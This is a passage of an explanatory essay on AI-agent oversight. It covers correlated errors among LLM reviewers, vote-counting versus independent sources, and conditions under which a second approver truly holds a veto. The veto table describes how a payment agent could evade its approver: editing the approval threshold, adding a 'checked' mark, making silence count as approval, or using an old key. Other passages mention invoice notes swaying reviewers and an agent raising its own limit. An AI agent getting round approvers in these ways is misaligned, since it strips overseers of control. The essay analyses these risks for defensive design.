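Adding a second source helped far more than adding a second model. But the models were very small, with about 4 billion parameters each, and they approved many unsafe actions even with an independent source. Zheng and colleagues also built stale shared data into the benchmark, which gives a second source more to correct. In a separate check on financial documents, the advantage of a second source disappeared. The result is good evidence for operations work with stale data, but the exact figures probably won't carry over to stronger models.

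Accurate evidence can also go out of date after the vote. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having another program change the database between the last check and the action. The change happened too late for the votes to reflect it. Checking every condition in the same database transaction as the action prevented all unsafe effects in 216 runs. For the replica, this would mean counting the active queries again at the moment of deletion.

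### How often different models make the same mistake

Even with accurate data, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

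A majority can therefore do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often didn't select it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

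p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and no correlation, both are wrong 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is 6%.

That correlation is realistic for strong models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models judged which of two responses was better. Each was 91–93% accurate on the 400 pairs, but they erred on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

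Another way to express this is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so not every "error" is a clear mistake.

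A higher number of effective votes doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six strong ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Average correlations can also hide cases in which every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, more than twice as many as expected from their pairwise correlations. No vote among those models could have produced a right answer to any of the 17.

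Choosing models from different families is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. By contrast, a second family helped in *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs. A Gemini model approved false solutions to an open problem in three of twelve cases, and a GPT model rejected all three. A different model can catch another model's reasoning mistakes, but it can't recover a fact missing from the data both received.

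Letting reviewers see one another's opinions before voting gives them another shared source. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes a test in which six models received the same wrong verdict from a supposed peer. The panel's false-alarm rate rose from 43% to 100%. The pressure made reviewers flag harmless material, so it might also lead reviewers voting on actions to block safe ones.

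Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "x is smaller than y" and "x is larger than y". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this method wouldn't expose the stale monitoring data, because the reviewers would consistently accept "no queries are running" and reject the opposite.

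### Counting sources instead of reviewers

In a follow-up paper, *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) use a gate that counts independent data sources instead of agents' votes. A set number of these sources must support the diagnosis behind an action. The gate then allows the action only if it would be safe in every situation the evidence hasn't ruled out.

Suppose a company's main database stops responding. If it has crashed, a replica should take over. But if a network fault has cut it off while it is still running, promoting a replica would leave two databases accepting conflicting changes. Five agents agreeing that the database has crashed wouldn't settle which had happened. The gate waits and runs read-only checks, for example through a separate management connection, until enough independent evidence rules out the network fault.

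This can make agents too cautious. In a 40-case pilot with an earlier, stricter check, the system blocked every unsafe action but carried out none of the 19 repairs it should have made. He and Yu then added feedback on rejected proposals and the read-only checks. Someone also has to list the possible situations in advance, and the gate can't account for any that are missing.

### A vote as evidence and a vote as permission

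Better sources make the reviewers' verdict more reliable, but they don't settle who may delete the replica. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, five approvals give

Reviewer 1 says delete, …, Reviewer 5 says delete

These statements don't authorize a deletion unless somebody controls "delete". If none of the reviewers does, more approvals don't help, because each adds another "says" and no "controls". The company can supply the missing premise with a rule that the agent may delete a replica when three of the five approve. The permission then comes from the company's decision to adopt the rule, and the votes only satisfy its condition. As with the rule to pay every genuine invoice, anyone who can change what three reviewers read can now cause a deletion.

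Under that rule, the company uses the votes as evidence that a deletion is safe, so it can reasonably replace a reviewer that is often wrong, or count two reviewers that rely on the same source as one.

A vote can also grant or withhold permission. Suppose large payments need the approval of both the finance manager and a director. The director may refuse because the invoice looks doubtful or because the company should keep the cash. The refusal stands even if the manager and five accurate agents think the payment is sensible, and even if the director has been wrong before.

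A three-of-five rule is fine for pooling evidence, but it allows an action to go ahead even if one or two reviewers refuse. If each of the five is entitled to stop the action, approval must be unanimous.

Evidence and permission also fail in different ways. If the manager and the director both approve a payment after reading the same outdated report, their consent is still valid, but their agreement is poor evidence that the payment is wise. If five agents with excellent independent sources favor the payment but the director hasn't approved it, there is strong evidence for the payment but no permission to make it.

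### When a second approver can really refuse

Two names on an approval form don't guarantee that two parties are needed to make the action happen. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) group the parts of a system by who controls them, including who can update them or reset their passwords. They then work out the smallest groups that can make an action happen.

In one of their examples, an AI agent requests a transfer, a policy service authorizes it, and two other components deliver the request and post the payment. If one party administers all four, it can make the transfer alone. If a second party controls the final component, including its rules and updates, the transfer requires both parties. Similarly, if a company requires two of three people to approve a payment but one administrator can recover all three accounts, that administrator can supply both approvals.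 Shared control reduces the number of independent approvers, much as reviewers who rely on the same data provide less independent evidence.

Wu and colleagues give four conditions for an independent veto. The examples here apply them to a company's payment agent and a second approver.

| Condition | How the second approver could lose the veto |
|---|---|
| The agent can't change the approver's rule | The agent can edit the amount above which a second approval is required |
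| The agent can't supply everything the approver relies on | The approver is a program that accepts any invoice marked "checked", and the agent can add the mark |
| The agent can't switch the approver off | The agent can change a setting so that silence counts as approval |
| No route avoids the approver | The bank also accepts payments made with an old key |

The last condition covers routes open to anyone, not just the agent. If an administrator can install maintenance software that sends payments directly, the veto fails, even when the payment agent can't use that software.

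The second condition is the hardest to meet when the approver is another AI agent. A reviewer that reads only the payment agent's summary may run on separate hardware and use a different company's model, but the payment agent still determines nearly everything the reviewer knows about the payment. To add an independent restriction, the reviewer needs information or a decision that the payment agent doesn't control.

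Wu and colleagues work at a security company, and their cases are constructed examples, not studies of real systems. Their result also depends on listing every route to the action, which is difficult when an agent can find forgotten keys. The four conditions also don't ensure that the approver uses the veto well, since a tired person who approves every prompt still has a veto.

### Three reviewers for one supplier

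Suppose three agents must all confirm a supplier's new account number before a company's payment agent can pay it. If all three use the same supplier file, one outdated entry can mislead them all. The company could instead have one agent check the file, another check the account holder's name with the bank, and a third phone the supplier to confirm the account number. But if the third agent gets the phone number from the file, the file still affects two of the three checks.

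The other sources need the same scrutiny, because a note in an invoice can influence every reviewer that reads it. If all three reviewers consult a ledger that wrongly lists last week's bill as unpaid, they may approve a second payment.

The reviewers' agreement also doesn't let the agent take money from the reserve fund, or raise its own limit after a hundred correct payments, unless the company has given the reviewers power over those decisions. If a trainee with no right to pay suppliers makes the request, the reviewers may correctly confirm the account and have no reason to object. A finance manager with the power to veto the payment can refuse it if the request shows who made it.

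The manager could also stop a series of twenty 490-euro payments before they use up the money for wages. Each request would have to show the running total, because each payment looks harmless by itself.
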